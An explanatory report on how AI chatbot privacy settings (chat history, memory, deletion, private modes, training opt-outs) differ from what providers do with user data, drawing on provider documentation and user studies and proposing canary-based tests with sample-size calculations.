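# Gaps between what AI product settings promise and what systems actually do

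## What a setting controls, and where the data can go

AI chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents (systems that act through tools, for example by sending email or editing files) have settings that let users limit what the product records, remembers, keeps, shares or learns from. A setting's promise is whatever the provider says the setting does, whether on the switch itself, in the help pages, in the privacy policy or in advertising. A gap is any difference between what a reasonable user would take that promise to mean and what the system does.

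In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) counted 788 such settings and actions in the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. They did not check whether these work as documented. Checking is harder, in large part because a message to a chatbot goes to more than one place, and no common setting covers them all.

### One message and its copies

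Suppose a user dictates to a chatbot on a phone, "Find a quiet hotel in Lyon, close to the hospital, for the night before my scan." The user has connected the chatbot to a calendar and an email account.

The phone makes the first copy, which may hold more than the request. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that recording may begin a few seconds before the Gemini assistant activates, and that a noise resembling "Hey Google" can activate it by accident. The request then travels to the provider's servers, which need it in readable form to answer it. The provider also logs the circumstances of the request. Google lists device identifiers, crash data and interaction logs among the things it collects. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, even files that a user uploads through ChatGPT's desktop app for Mac go to cloud storage and not to the computer's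 own disk.

Data can also go into the chat history, the list of past conversations that the user can reread. ChatGPT may save files separately from a chat, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting the chat does not delete those files.

The assistant may also put the scan into its memory, the information about a user that it keeps between conversations. It can save a fact ("has a hospital appointment in Lyon") or consult old chats when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as stored separately from chats. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory, and deleting the memory does not change the chat. The user's spoken sentence is now in two records, and the assistant could use either to bring up the scan again.

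People may read the message too. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to view user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This protects the user's identity, but it also means that deleting the chat later does not remove the reviewed copy.

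Backups hold another copy of the data. Google's cloud documentation describes backup systems that take periodic snapshots of the live systems and retire old snapshots as new ones replace them. A message deleted from the live system can therefore remain in a snapshot until that snapshot is retired. Google also notes that each of its storage systems has its own deletion process, so the copies are not all deleted at the same time.

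If the settings allow it, the provider may copy the conversation into a training set and train a model on it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers rather than storing the text as a file, although models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. Removing a conversation from a trained model is therefore not the same as deleting a file. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when users switch training off, their data will stay in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

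Two more routes take data to parties other than the provider. If the user reopens the chat in a browser, the page may contain trackers, which are pieces of code from advertising or analytics companies that send those companies data about the page and its user. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, examined 20 popular chatbot websites and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. Some of this sharing is almost accidental, as when a chatbot puts a word from the user's prompt into the page title and a tracker routinely collects page titles.

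The other route is through connected tools, since the assistant has to share the dates with someone to book the hotel. Kochar and colleagues describe a similar trip in which the user's assistant passes the job to a travel agent's system, which passes the name and dates to a hotel's system and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first link in this chain. Connected tools also bring data in, since the assistant may copy details from the calendar into the chat. OpenAI says that disconnecting the calendar afterwards stops future access but does not delete conversations that already used its data.

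### What each common setting reaches

The table shows what six settings usually control. It is based mainly on documentation from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for their consumer chatbots; other products differ in detail.

| Setting | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| History off | New chats stay out of the visible list | Short-term server copies, safety review, data already in other services |
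| Memory off | The assistant stops personalising answers from saved facts and old chats | The chats themselves, and any training on them |
| Delete a chat | The chat leaves the user's view at once and live storage later | Separately saved memories and files, reviewed copies, backups for a time, models already trained |
| Private mode | The chat stays out of history, new memories and training | A temporary copy, safety review |
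| Training opt-out | New chats stay out of future training | History, memory, safety review, models already trained |
| Microphone off | The app receives no new sound | Earlier recordings and transcripts, anything the user types |

Private mode, often called temporary or incognito chat, mostly controls what is saved from a conversation, and doesn't always keep earlier data out of it. In ChatGPT, users choose at the start of a temporary chat whether it can use existing memories, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The answer to the hotel request could therefore be influenced by old memories even if the chat creates no new ones.

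What "history off" does varies more between products than the effect of any other setting. Gemini's version, called Keep Activity, also controls whether Google may train on the chats, so a user who wants a record of past chats has to accept training on them. OpenAI's original switch for chat history also turned off training, though the company still kept new conversations for a limited period. OpenAI separated the two controls in April 2024, according to *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025).

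Gemini's audio controls are confusing because they are spread across several settings. On Android, Gemini runs inside the Google app and uses that app's microphone permission, even if the user installed Gemini separately. Another setting controls whether Google may use voice recordings to improve its services, but Keep Activity covers the transcripts of those same spoken chats.

Some uses of data often have no opt-out setting. Kochar and colleagues found a documented way to opt out of human review in only 6 of 30 products, and a way to opt out of analytics or product-improvement use in 7 of the 29 where the question applied.

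### Training, retention and memory are separate matters

Retention is how long the provider keeps data, including after the user deletes it. Training is the use of that data to build or adjust models. Memory is what one user's assistant carries into that user's later conversations. People tend to confuse the three, and the word "remember" adds to the confusion. OpenAI tells its users that memory and model training are "separate settings".

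In the hotel request, if the user opts out of training, the chat stays in the history and the assistant may still remember the scan. If the user turns memory off and leaves training on, the assistant stops bringing up the scan, but OpenAI may still train on the conversation. OpenAI notes that if a user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history. A 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted changed only retention, and OpenAI said at the time that the order did not alter anyone's training setting.

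Providers can still link the three. At Anthropic, permission to train also lets the company keep de-identified copies of the data in its training pipelines for years. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a legal comparison of five chatbots, Christakis (2026) observes that Anthropic's training setting therefore also affects retention, though deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. Because one setting may control both training and retention, a tester has to check each.

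### Four kinds of gap

A setting and its promise can come apart in four ways.

- The setting fails. A user turns the microphone off, and the app goes on sending sound.
- The setting works but covers less than its label suggests. A user turns off precise location in the Google app, and Gemini may still receive it from Google Maps.
- Something else overrides the setting. A user opts out of training and later clicks "thumbs up" on an answer, which allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. A court order to preserve deleted chats is another override.
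- The user misreads the setting. Someone takes "temporary chat" to mean that the provider stores nothing.

Of the four cases, only a failing setting is a malfunction. In the other three, the software may be working as its designers intended, so a purely technical test can miss them.

The line between narrow coverage and misreading is not sharp. If most people misunderstand a label in the same way, it seems fairer to blame the label, and the case looks more like narrow coverage than misreading. Christakis writes that many users think an opt-out protects them completely, which it rarely does. That is plausible, but he concedes that there is little research on what chatbot users expect.

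Overrides raise a similar problem, because providers disclose many of them as stated exceptions to a setting. The disputed case is the feedback click, which Mireshghallah and Li call deceptive. Christakis more mildly describes the resulting opt-out as partial, but he points out that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, mentions its version of the exception on a help page and not beside the switch. This placement matters a good deal, because a user who reads the exception before clicking still gets everything the provider promised, but one who sees only the switch has good reason to expect more than the system delivers.

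A company can also claim to collect more data than it does. For example, a marketing firm might tell advertisers that it listens to conversations through people's phones when it actually buys ordinary mailing lists. A test that found no recording would be evidence against the firm's advertising claim.

A setting can also do more than its provider promised. Jazlan and colleagues found much less third-party tracking in private chats than in normal ones. They found no names, email addresses or conversation content going to third parties in the private sessions they recorded. The notices shown when a private chat opens focus on retention, training and personalisation, and do not describe private mode as protection against trackers.

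### What an outsider can see

What an outsider can observe decides how anyone can test a setting, and the places on the message's route differ greatly in this respect.

Network traffic is among the easiest things to watch, because the tester owns the device that sends it. Jazlan and colleagues recorded what the Chrome browser sent during each chat, decoded it, and searched it for the prompt and for the name and email address of their test account, including scrambled versions of these. A match shows that the browser sent the data to a particular address, but not where the data went afterward. On ChatGPT, they saw requests to OpenAI's own domain that contained fields associated with Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services, but they could not tell from browser traffic whether those services receive the data. A tester can see a little further by running the receiving end, such as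 a mailbox or a connected tool, and reading what arrives.

An AI agent's answers can show whether it still has access to deleted data. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents by giving each one information about two personas, then questioning it with its full memory, with part of that memory removed, and after deleting both the chat history and the stored memories. The researchers waited 48 hours after deletion before asking. If an agent can still produce a detail that it could have got only from the deleted material, a copy of that detail, or something derived from it, remains somewhere the agent can reach.

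An assistant's silence about the scan does not prove that it has lost the information, because it may simply not be using it. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete its source. ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers also leaves out some details.

Users mostly cannot see what happens in server logs, backups, human review and training sets. Nothing on the user's screen changes when a backup expires, and users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has read a particular chat. Training is hard to detect. A later model might repeat an odd phrase that someone planted in a conversation, but if it does not, the tester has learned very little. A researcher can test memory by asking the assistant a question, but finding out whether a deleted chat has left the backups requires the provider's cooperation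 or somebody with the legal power to demand its records.

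## Turning a setting's wording into claims that can be tested

Before testing a setting, a tester has to decide what would count as a failure, and the provider's wording rarely settles this. A promise not to train on a user's chats might or might not cover voice recordings, last year's chats, or chats the user rated thumbs-down. A tester who decides these points only after seeing the results can make almost any result look like a success or a failure.

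### Six questions to ask of a promise

A setting's promise can be tested by splitting it into smaller claims, each of which some observation could contradict. Six questions identify most of these claims.

1. Whose data does the promise cover? Providers often treat business accounts, teenagers and people who have not signed in differently from ordinary adult accounts.
2. Which data does it cover? Typed messages, voice, uploaded files and a coding agent's files may each have their own setting.
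3. Which use does it stop? A provider can stop training on a chat and still store it, let staff read it or use it to choose advertisements.
4. From when? An opt-out may cover only later data, or earlier data too.
5. For how long? A promise to delete something needs a deadline, and the deadline needs a starting point, such as the last message or the moment the user closes the chat.
6. With what exceptions? Stated exceptions, or carve-outs, commonly include safety review, legal duties and feedback that the user submits.

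The tester copies the exact wording from the switch, the help pages and the privacy policy, notes the date, and answers each question from that wording alone. Where the wording gives no answer, the tester writes down both the narrowest answer the words allow and the answer a reasonable user would assume. If the product's behavior contradicts the narrow answer, the setting has failed. If it contradicts only the wider answer, the setting covers less than its label suggests, which is a different complaint and also needs evidence about what users assume.

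### One sentence from OpenAI

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, "Once you opt out, new conversations will not be used to train our models." The table compares this sentence with what OpenAI adds elsewhere on the page and in its guide to ChatGPT's data controls.

| Question | Answer in the sentence | What OpenAI adds elsewhere |
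|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | "You" | Business accounts are out of training by default. A parent may control the setting on a linked teenager's account. For someone who has not signed in, the choice applies only in that browser. |
| Which data? | "Conversations" | Voice mode has a separate training control, and so do the full working environments in Codex. |
| Which use? | Training OpenAI's models | Memory and the personalisation of ads have their own settings. |
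| From when? | After the opt-out, for "new" conversations | No answer for a new message in an old conversation |
| For how long? | No answer | Opting out does not delete saved chats. |
| With what exceptions? | None | Feedback lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. OpenAI may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even with the switch off. |

Even "opt out" has more than one meaning here, because OpenAI offers both a privacy portal and a switch inside ChatGPT. Another version of the page, on OpenAI's main website and dated 13 March 2026, says that opting out through the portal also covered Sora, the company's video generator, but using the switch in ChatGPT did not. That version contains the same sentence about new conversations but omits the feedback exception, so someone who read only that version would expect a thumbs-down to have no effect on training.

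"New" is probably the hardest word in the sentence. Suppose a user opts out on Monday and on Tuesday adds a message to a conversation from the week before. OpenAI does not explain whether "new" refers to the message or the conversation. Other providers differ on whether an opt-out covers earlier chats. When a user turns training off, Anthropic promises to leave both previous and new chats out of future training. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, applies its opt-out only to data that it collects afterwards. A training run that started after the opt-out and used a chat from before it would therefore break Anthropic's promise but not Perplexity's.

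"Train" is also vague. Christakis distinguishes four activities that providers tend to group under "improvement": training future models on conversations, adjusting models after their main training, building safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful messages), and product analytics. A safety classifier is a model, so a strict reader could argue that OpenAI's sentence covers it. According to Christakis, Anthropic avoids this dispute by stating an exception that lets it use flagged conversations to improve its safety models even if the user has turned training off.

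After all this, the sentence and its surroundings yield several separate claims, including these:

- If a signed-in user turns the switch off on the web, it is also off on that user's phone.
- Turning the switch off leaves existing chats in the history.
- OpenAI does not train on a typed ChatGPT conversation that the user starts after opting out and never rates, unless it takes place in a Daybreak session.

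Anyone can check the first two in a few minutes. The claim about training is the one people care about, but checking it takes statistical tests on the finished model or evidence from inside the company.

### What providers document

Kochar and colleagues made the broadest survey of such wording. They started with the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies, then added xAI and DeepSeek because many people use their chatbots. Four of the 22 companies had no suitable product, so the researchers collected privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for the other 18 in October 2026. One AI agent fetched candidate pages, another rechecked them, and the researchers then reviewed every page. They found 788 settings and actions across 30 products, with 48 in ChatGPT but only 9 in DeepSeek.

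| What the user can do | Products that document a way to do it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of training | 18 of 29 |
| Set how long the provider keeps data | 16 of 30 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Stop wake words and always-on listening | 7 of 17 |
| Refuse human review | 6 of 30 |

The totals differ because some choices do not apply to every product. Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default, and the share fell to 19% for opt-outs that users must request from the company. A tester therefore often has to open a new account to find out whether a setting starts on or off. The default matters because it applies to everyone who never opens the settings menu.

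Kochar and colleagues built prototype agents to show that software could respect such preferences, but they did not test the companies' own products. The figure of 6 out of 30 for human review could therefore be too high, because some of the six opt-outs may not work. It could also be too low, because the researchers worked from the United States and could not always see documentation behind a login, so they may have missed opt-outs in other products. The number of settings is also a poor measure of protection, because one setting without exceptions could protect users more than a dozen narrow ones.

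Reading the documents is hard even for specialists. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues studied 28 documents covering six American chatbots, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Six of the documents were for OpenAI alone. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. They write in the text that Google gives no clear way to opt out, but in their summary table they credit it with one.

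The feedback exception is just as easy to miss. Christakis found it at both OpenAI and xAI in February 2026, but King and colleagues had marked user feedback as "not specified" among OpenAI's sources of training data. They may have overlooked the exception, or it may have been missing from the pages they read, as it was from the March 2026 version of OpenAI's page. Either way, a tester should not use the feedback buttons unless they are testing the effect of feedback.

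Both studies also link Anthropic's training setting to how long it stores data, giving 30 days for users who opted out and five years for those who did not. Anthropic has since changed or clarified these periods. It now applies the five-year limit only to de-identified data from chats that the user starts or resumes after allowing training. On the same page, it gives the 30-day figure only for chats that the user deletes. Its general rule for other data is "as long as reasonably necessary", and no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken that rule. A tester who relied on either study's 30-day figure for opted-out users would be testing a promise that Anthropic no longer makes on that page.

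### How long private chats last

Private modes come with more specific time limits. Kochar and colleagues list 30 days for Claude, 72 hours for Gemini and 24 hours for Perplexity. The providers' help pages, including Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and a Perplexity page on missing threads, give the same periods. The consumer organisation Which? also gives 24 hours for Perplexity.

| Private mode | Stated storage time | What can change it |
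|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days | If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one. |
| Claude incognito chat | 30 days | An organisation on an Enterprise plan can set a longer period. |
| Gemini temporary chat | 72 hours | Google may keep a chat for longer if a reviewer has read it. |
| Perplexity incognito thread | 24 hours | "Expire" may not mean "delete". |

Perplexity says that incognito threads "expire". This could mean that the company deletes the threads or only that users can no longer open them, and both look the same on the screen.

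Exceptions can allow a company to keep chats far longer than the main retention period it states. Google lets human reviewers read temporary chats for safety purposes, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. If both rules apply to the same chat, Google could keep it well beyond the stated 72 hours. When users who have turned off Keep Activity, Gemini's history setting, send feedback, they also send their last 24 hours of chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the attached chats for up to three years. Anthropic keeps chats that its safety systems flag for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It does not explain on either of its pages whether this includes incognito chats.

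Storage time can depend on the model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

### Setting up the test

Anthropic promises that Claude will not add incognito chats to its memory. A tester could check this by mentioning a pet tortoise called Pellworth Oriel in an incognito chat, closing the chat, and later asking in an ordinary conversation what pets the user has. The tortoise is a canary value, an unusual, invented detail that shows where data went if it appears later.

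A dog called Max would be a poor canary because a model might guess the name. If the tester draws a name at random from a list of a million, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The name should not look like a password or a card number, which the provider may filter out. Every account and every route should have its own canary, so that the tester can tell which chat any name that turns up came from. For the same reason, the tester must never type a canary into a search engine, an email or anywhere else the assistant might pick it up.

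The test needs at least three new accounts, each with its own clean browser profile so that nothing carries over from earlier use. One account receives the canary in an incognito chat. A comparison account receives its canary in an ordinary chat with memory switched on. A control account receives no canary, and the tester asks it the same questions.

If the incognito account doesn't mention the tortoise and the comparison account recalls its own canary, the setting has passed that trial. If neither recalls anything, the trial is inconclusive, because the assistant might not have mentioned the tortoise whatever the setting. *FORGETMENOT* included a similar check by first questioning agents while they still had their full memory. If the control account produces a canary, either the name was too easy to guess or the tester revealed it somewhere.

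Tests on fresh accounts might miss faults that affect only old ones. Most real users have old accounts, perhaps with settings left over from earlier versions of the product, so part of the test is worth repeating on accounts that people have used for years.

The tester should change one setting at a time. If they turn off memory and chat history together and the assistant forgets something the user told it, either change could be responsible. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten on/off switches have 1,024 combinations. A reasonable compromise is to test each switch alone and then the pairs that the documentation links. In Gemini, for example, some connected apps stop working when the user turns off Keep Activity.

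Repeated runs are necessary because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Providers may also update a model overnight or try out a feature on only some users. The tester should therefore run the accounts at the same time, so that an update isn't mistaken for the effect of the setting. Before starting, the tester should decide which answers count as recall. Ideally, the person who judges borderline answers, such as "You have a tortoise" without the name, does not know which account they came from.

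Finally, the tester needs dated records: a saved copy of the promise, screenshots of the switch before and after each run, the app version, the model, the country and the full answers. Promises change quickly, and King and colleagues had to revise their findings before publication because Anthropic, which had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats by default. Without a copy of the old wording, a provider and a tester could disagree even though each correctly described a different version of the page.

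### How many trials are enough

Suppose a setting fails in a share *p* of cases. A single trial then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a setting fails 1% of the time, 300 trials have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of revealing at least one failure. Ten trials have only about a 10% chance, so a handful of successful runs is weak evidence that the setting works.

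If a setting fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The exact formula, rounded up, gives 29 trials for a setting that fails one time in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand.

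The same calculation works in reverse. If *n* trials produce no failures, the tester can put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. In a product with 100 million users, a fault in 1% of accounts would affect a million people.

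This limit assumes that the test detects every failure, which the comparison account can check. If that account, with memory switched on, recalls its canary in only 60% of trials, the test would probably also miss about 40% of real failures. Dividing the limit by 0.6 corrects for this, raising it from 1% to about 1.7% for 300 clean trials.

The trials must also be independent, and testers can easily fail to notice when they are not. Suppose a fault affects 1% of accounts but shows up in every chat on those accounts. Three hundred chats spread over ten accounts then amount to only ten independent trials, and the chance of catching the fault is about 10%, not 95%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 separate accounts, which is expensive and may break the provider's rules on multiple accounts.

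The results apply only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred trials without a failure in English on the web set no upper limit on the failure rate in the Android app or in voice mode. The tester can either spread the trials over the devices, languages and account types that real users have, or limit the conclusion to English on the web.

Showing that a setting fails takes fewer trials. If a provider promises that something never happens, one well-documented case refutes the promise, provided that the control account did not show the same behavior and the tester can rule out a stated exception. But one case reveals little about how often the setting fails. Three failures in 300 independent trials suggest a rate of about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

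## Finding out what users believe the settings do

To show that a setting covers less than its label suggests, a tester needs evidence of what users think the label means. The tester's own intuition is a poor guide, because a tester who has read the help pages no longer sees the setting as an ordinary user does. A better method is to show users the screen, ask them to predict what will happen to a particular piece of data, and compare their predictions with the documented behavior.

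### Asking for predictions

Take the hotel request that mentioned a hospital scan. A participant looks at the chatbot's delete button and answers questions such as these:

- You delete this chat today. If you ask for weekend ideas tomorrow, could the assistant still mention the scan?
- Will the company still have a copy next week?
- If the company has already trained a model on the chat, will deleting the chat change that model?

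Each question covers one copy of the data, so a wrong answer shows which copy the participant overlooked. The tester writes the answer key beforehand from the provider's documentation and gives participants an "I don't know" option so that fewer of them guess.

It also helps to ask users separately what they think the company promises and what they think it will do. Someone who predicts that the company will keep a deleted chat forever may have misread the label, or may have understood it and not believed it.

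Researchers should ask users to predict what a setting does before explaining it, because taking part in a study can change what people think. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) gave people a chatbot with a privacy panel, and seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy or share data more cautiously.

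### Opt-outs, deletion and private modes

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) came closest to this method in *Hoovered up as a data point*. They recruited 211 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All the participants used chatbots at least monthly. They saw mock-up screens based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, with no company names, and predicted what three settings would do.

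For the training opt-out, 54% correctly predicted that the company would stop using their data in future but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data.

The share who understood the setting may be lower than 54%, because a third of people guessing among three answers would get it right. If everyone who didn't know had guessed at random, only about 31% would have known the answer. But random guesses would have split evenly between the two wrong answers, and the actual split was 36% to 10%, so many people apparently believe that opting out removes their data from the model.

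Predictions about deletion were more optimistic. The table shows when participants expected each result after pressing "Delete all chats".

| Expected result | At once | Within days | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can no longer open my chats | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| The company permanently deletes my chats | 76% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| The model loses what it learned from my chats | 32% | 11% | 9% | 47% |

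The question about when deleted chats are permanently erased has no single correct answer, because the mock-up was unbranded and had no documentation. But all except one of the participants had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats for 30 days, according to Malki and colleagues. Nearly nine in ten participants expected permanent deletion well before that.

Ordinary users might do worse than these participants. Some people in the pilot study did not know what model training was, so the researchers put a definition at the start of the survey. Only 61 of the 211 had known that they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a larger survey of 3,270 UK adults, found that many did not know how companies use their data or that they could opt out.

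Some of this confusion comes from ChatGPT's early design. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), only five knew that ChatGPT had a training opt-out. Users who wanted to opt out and keep their chat history then had to fill in a form that OpenAI linked to in a help article. Six interviewees expected the opt-out to work on single conversations, like a browser's incognito mode.

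There is less evidence about how people understand private modes. A participant in another study, by Kwesi and colleagues, liked anonymous chat because "I can just scream into the void basically". If the participant meant that nobody keeps a copy, even briefly, that was wrong for the private modes of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. But the participant may have meant only that the chat would not reappear in the history, which is correct. None of these studies had participants predict how long the provider keeps a private chat, though the question would be easy to add.

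### Why concern and trust are poor substitutes

Many surveys measure how worried or protected people feel, but those feelings don't show whether they understand a setting. A relaxed user may know what the company does and not mind, or may wrongly believe that the setting stops it.

Of the practices in Malki and colleagues' survey, training on chats worried people least, with 74% not at all or only slightly concerned. It was also the practice that most people had heard of. Yet 46% of the same participants wrongly predicted what opting out would do. Behavior is not a reliable guide to beliefs either. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* and found a "stark disconnect" between their concerns and their behavior.

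Users can feel less protected as they learn more. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues recruited 354 American adults through Prolific who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read descriptions of four of the study's nine settings and rated how each would change their sense of protection. The training opt-out ranked lowest, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deleting a conversation.

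Participants' comments help to explain this. Many had not considered that companies might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out. Someone who felt less protected after reading about it may therefore have understood the product better. Deletion, by contrast, was among the settings people found most reassuring, and it is the one for which Malki and colleagues' participants made such optimistic predictions.

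Kwesi and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed two or more multiple-choice questions on the correct definition of a setting. That makes sense in a study of attitudes, but a comprehension test would need to include them. One of the remaining participants still thought that "local-only processing", which keeps the AI's computation on the user's device, meant continuing a chat on another device. Another did not know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's.

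Asking people how much they know about AI doesn't reveal what they believe the settings do. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 participants compared chatbot answers that contained manipulative design patterns with neutral ones. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly were not consistently better at recognizing the patterns.

Research on smart speakers has similar findings. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that users' privacy worries poorly match what the devices actually do, and that people often respond by muting or moving the speaker.

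### Memories that users did not ask for

Misunderstanding a setting matters more when the product acts without being asked, because users then have little reason to look for the setting. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, measured how often ChatGPT creates memories without being asked. Eighty regular users, recruited through Prolific, requested their own data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT created the rest without one.

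The researchers found the requests by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". This search misses requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The listed phrases are also all in English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share of requested memories could therefore be somewhat higher than 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

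Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the entries. About 7%, or roughly 140 entries, contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health. That is more than the 84 requests, so ChatGPT probably saved some sensitive details without being asked, even though OpenAI's documentation indicated that it had trained the system not to. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling. When two researchers checked 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o's labels only 74%.

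None of this means the memory setting failed, since OpenAI's documentation states that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* points out that OpenAI's memory page, as of about February 2026, also told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A user who read only that sentence could easily assume that ChatGPT remembers only what they tell it to. Neither study asked users whether they assume this, so neither shows how common the belief is.

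Interviews give some idea of what users believe. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults recruited through disability organizations, mailing lists and online groups. One participant, aged between 65 and 74, learned only during the interview that assistants keep memory. Another said they didn't really notice when an assistant saved something. By contrast, a third regularly asked two assistants what information they had, found the answers "90% right", and corrected the rest.

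In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched 15 American adults try to remove information from a prototype AI assistant that held old chats and saved memories. They recruited eight participants through Prolific and seven through social recruitment, and all had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Each participant sent the assistant a message containing sensitive information, then could take any action to keep it from remembering that information.

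Only three participants found the memory controls without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, delete or stop keeping the information. Two deleted the conversation, which in ChatGPT can leave a saved memory in place.

Participants distinguished between deleting a chat, deleting a memory and asking the assistant to forget. One deleted both the chat and the related memories to "cover my bases", but was still unsure whether the AI could use the chat's contents. That doubt was reasonable, since all five agents in the *FORGETMENOT* audit still revealed some details after deletion.

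Some participants designed their own tests. One asked the assistant to forget a phone number and, once the assistant confirmed that it had, immediately asked for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Another proposed opening a new chat and asking about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one. This test is better because the ordinary conversation provides a comparison.

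### What 12 or 15 interviews can show

Small studies are good at discovering common misunderstandings. If one user in five misreads a setting in a particular way, a random sample of 15 users has about a 96% chance of including someone who does. If only one in fifty misreads it that way, the chance is 26%. Interviews can also reveal why people misread a setting, which a multiple-choice survey may miss if it doesn't include the right options.

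These studies are much worse at showing how common a misunderstanding is. Three of the 15 participants in Xu and colleagues' study found the memory controls. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. The sample was not random, and because the participants had already wanted an AI to forget something, they may have been more motivated than most people to look for the controls. They also used a prototype, so the result cannot show how many people would find the settings in ChatGPT. Taheri and colleagues warn that their counts show the range of experiences in their sample, not how common those experiences are among users.

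A survey of 211 people gives a much narrower range. In it, 36% expected opting out to clean up the model, and the share among similar users is plausibly between 30% and 42%. But Prolific participants are used to online forms and may find settings easier than most people do, and recruiting more of them would not correct for that.

### Bad readers or bad labels

Someone could argue that users who misread a setting should have read the documentation, since providers explain many exceptions there and can't fit them all beside a switch. Most of Malki and colleagues' participants also understood the training opt-out without a help page. Better wording might do little for people who distrust the company, such as the 59 participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study who doubted that any setting offers meaningful protection.

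But few people read the documentation. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 24% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, and the true figure may be lower, since an earlier British study found that fewer than 1% of people clicked on such policies. The mere existence of a policy can mislead people. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) cites surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites and companies.

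Even users who read the documentation may not learn what a setting does. A user quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complained that ChatGPT's training switch was now called "improve the model for everyone", while the guides still used the old name. Malki and colleagues concluded that no popular chatbot adequately explained that a model may retain what it has learned from deleted data, though Anthropic now mentions this for users who turn training off.

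The evidence that the label misleads users is strongest for deletion, where most participants made the same mistake. A short note beside the button saying how long the company keeps a copy might correct it. How participants understood the label is also close to the legal question of how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim. The evidence is more mixed for the training opt-out, where just over half of participants answered correctly.

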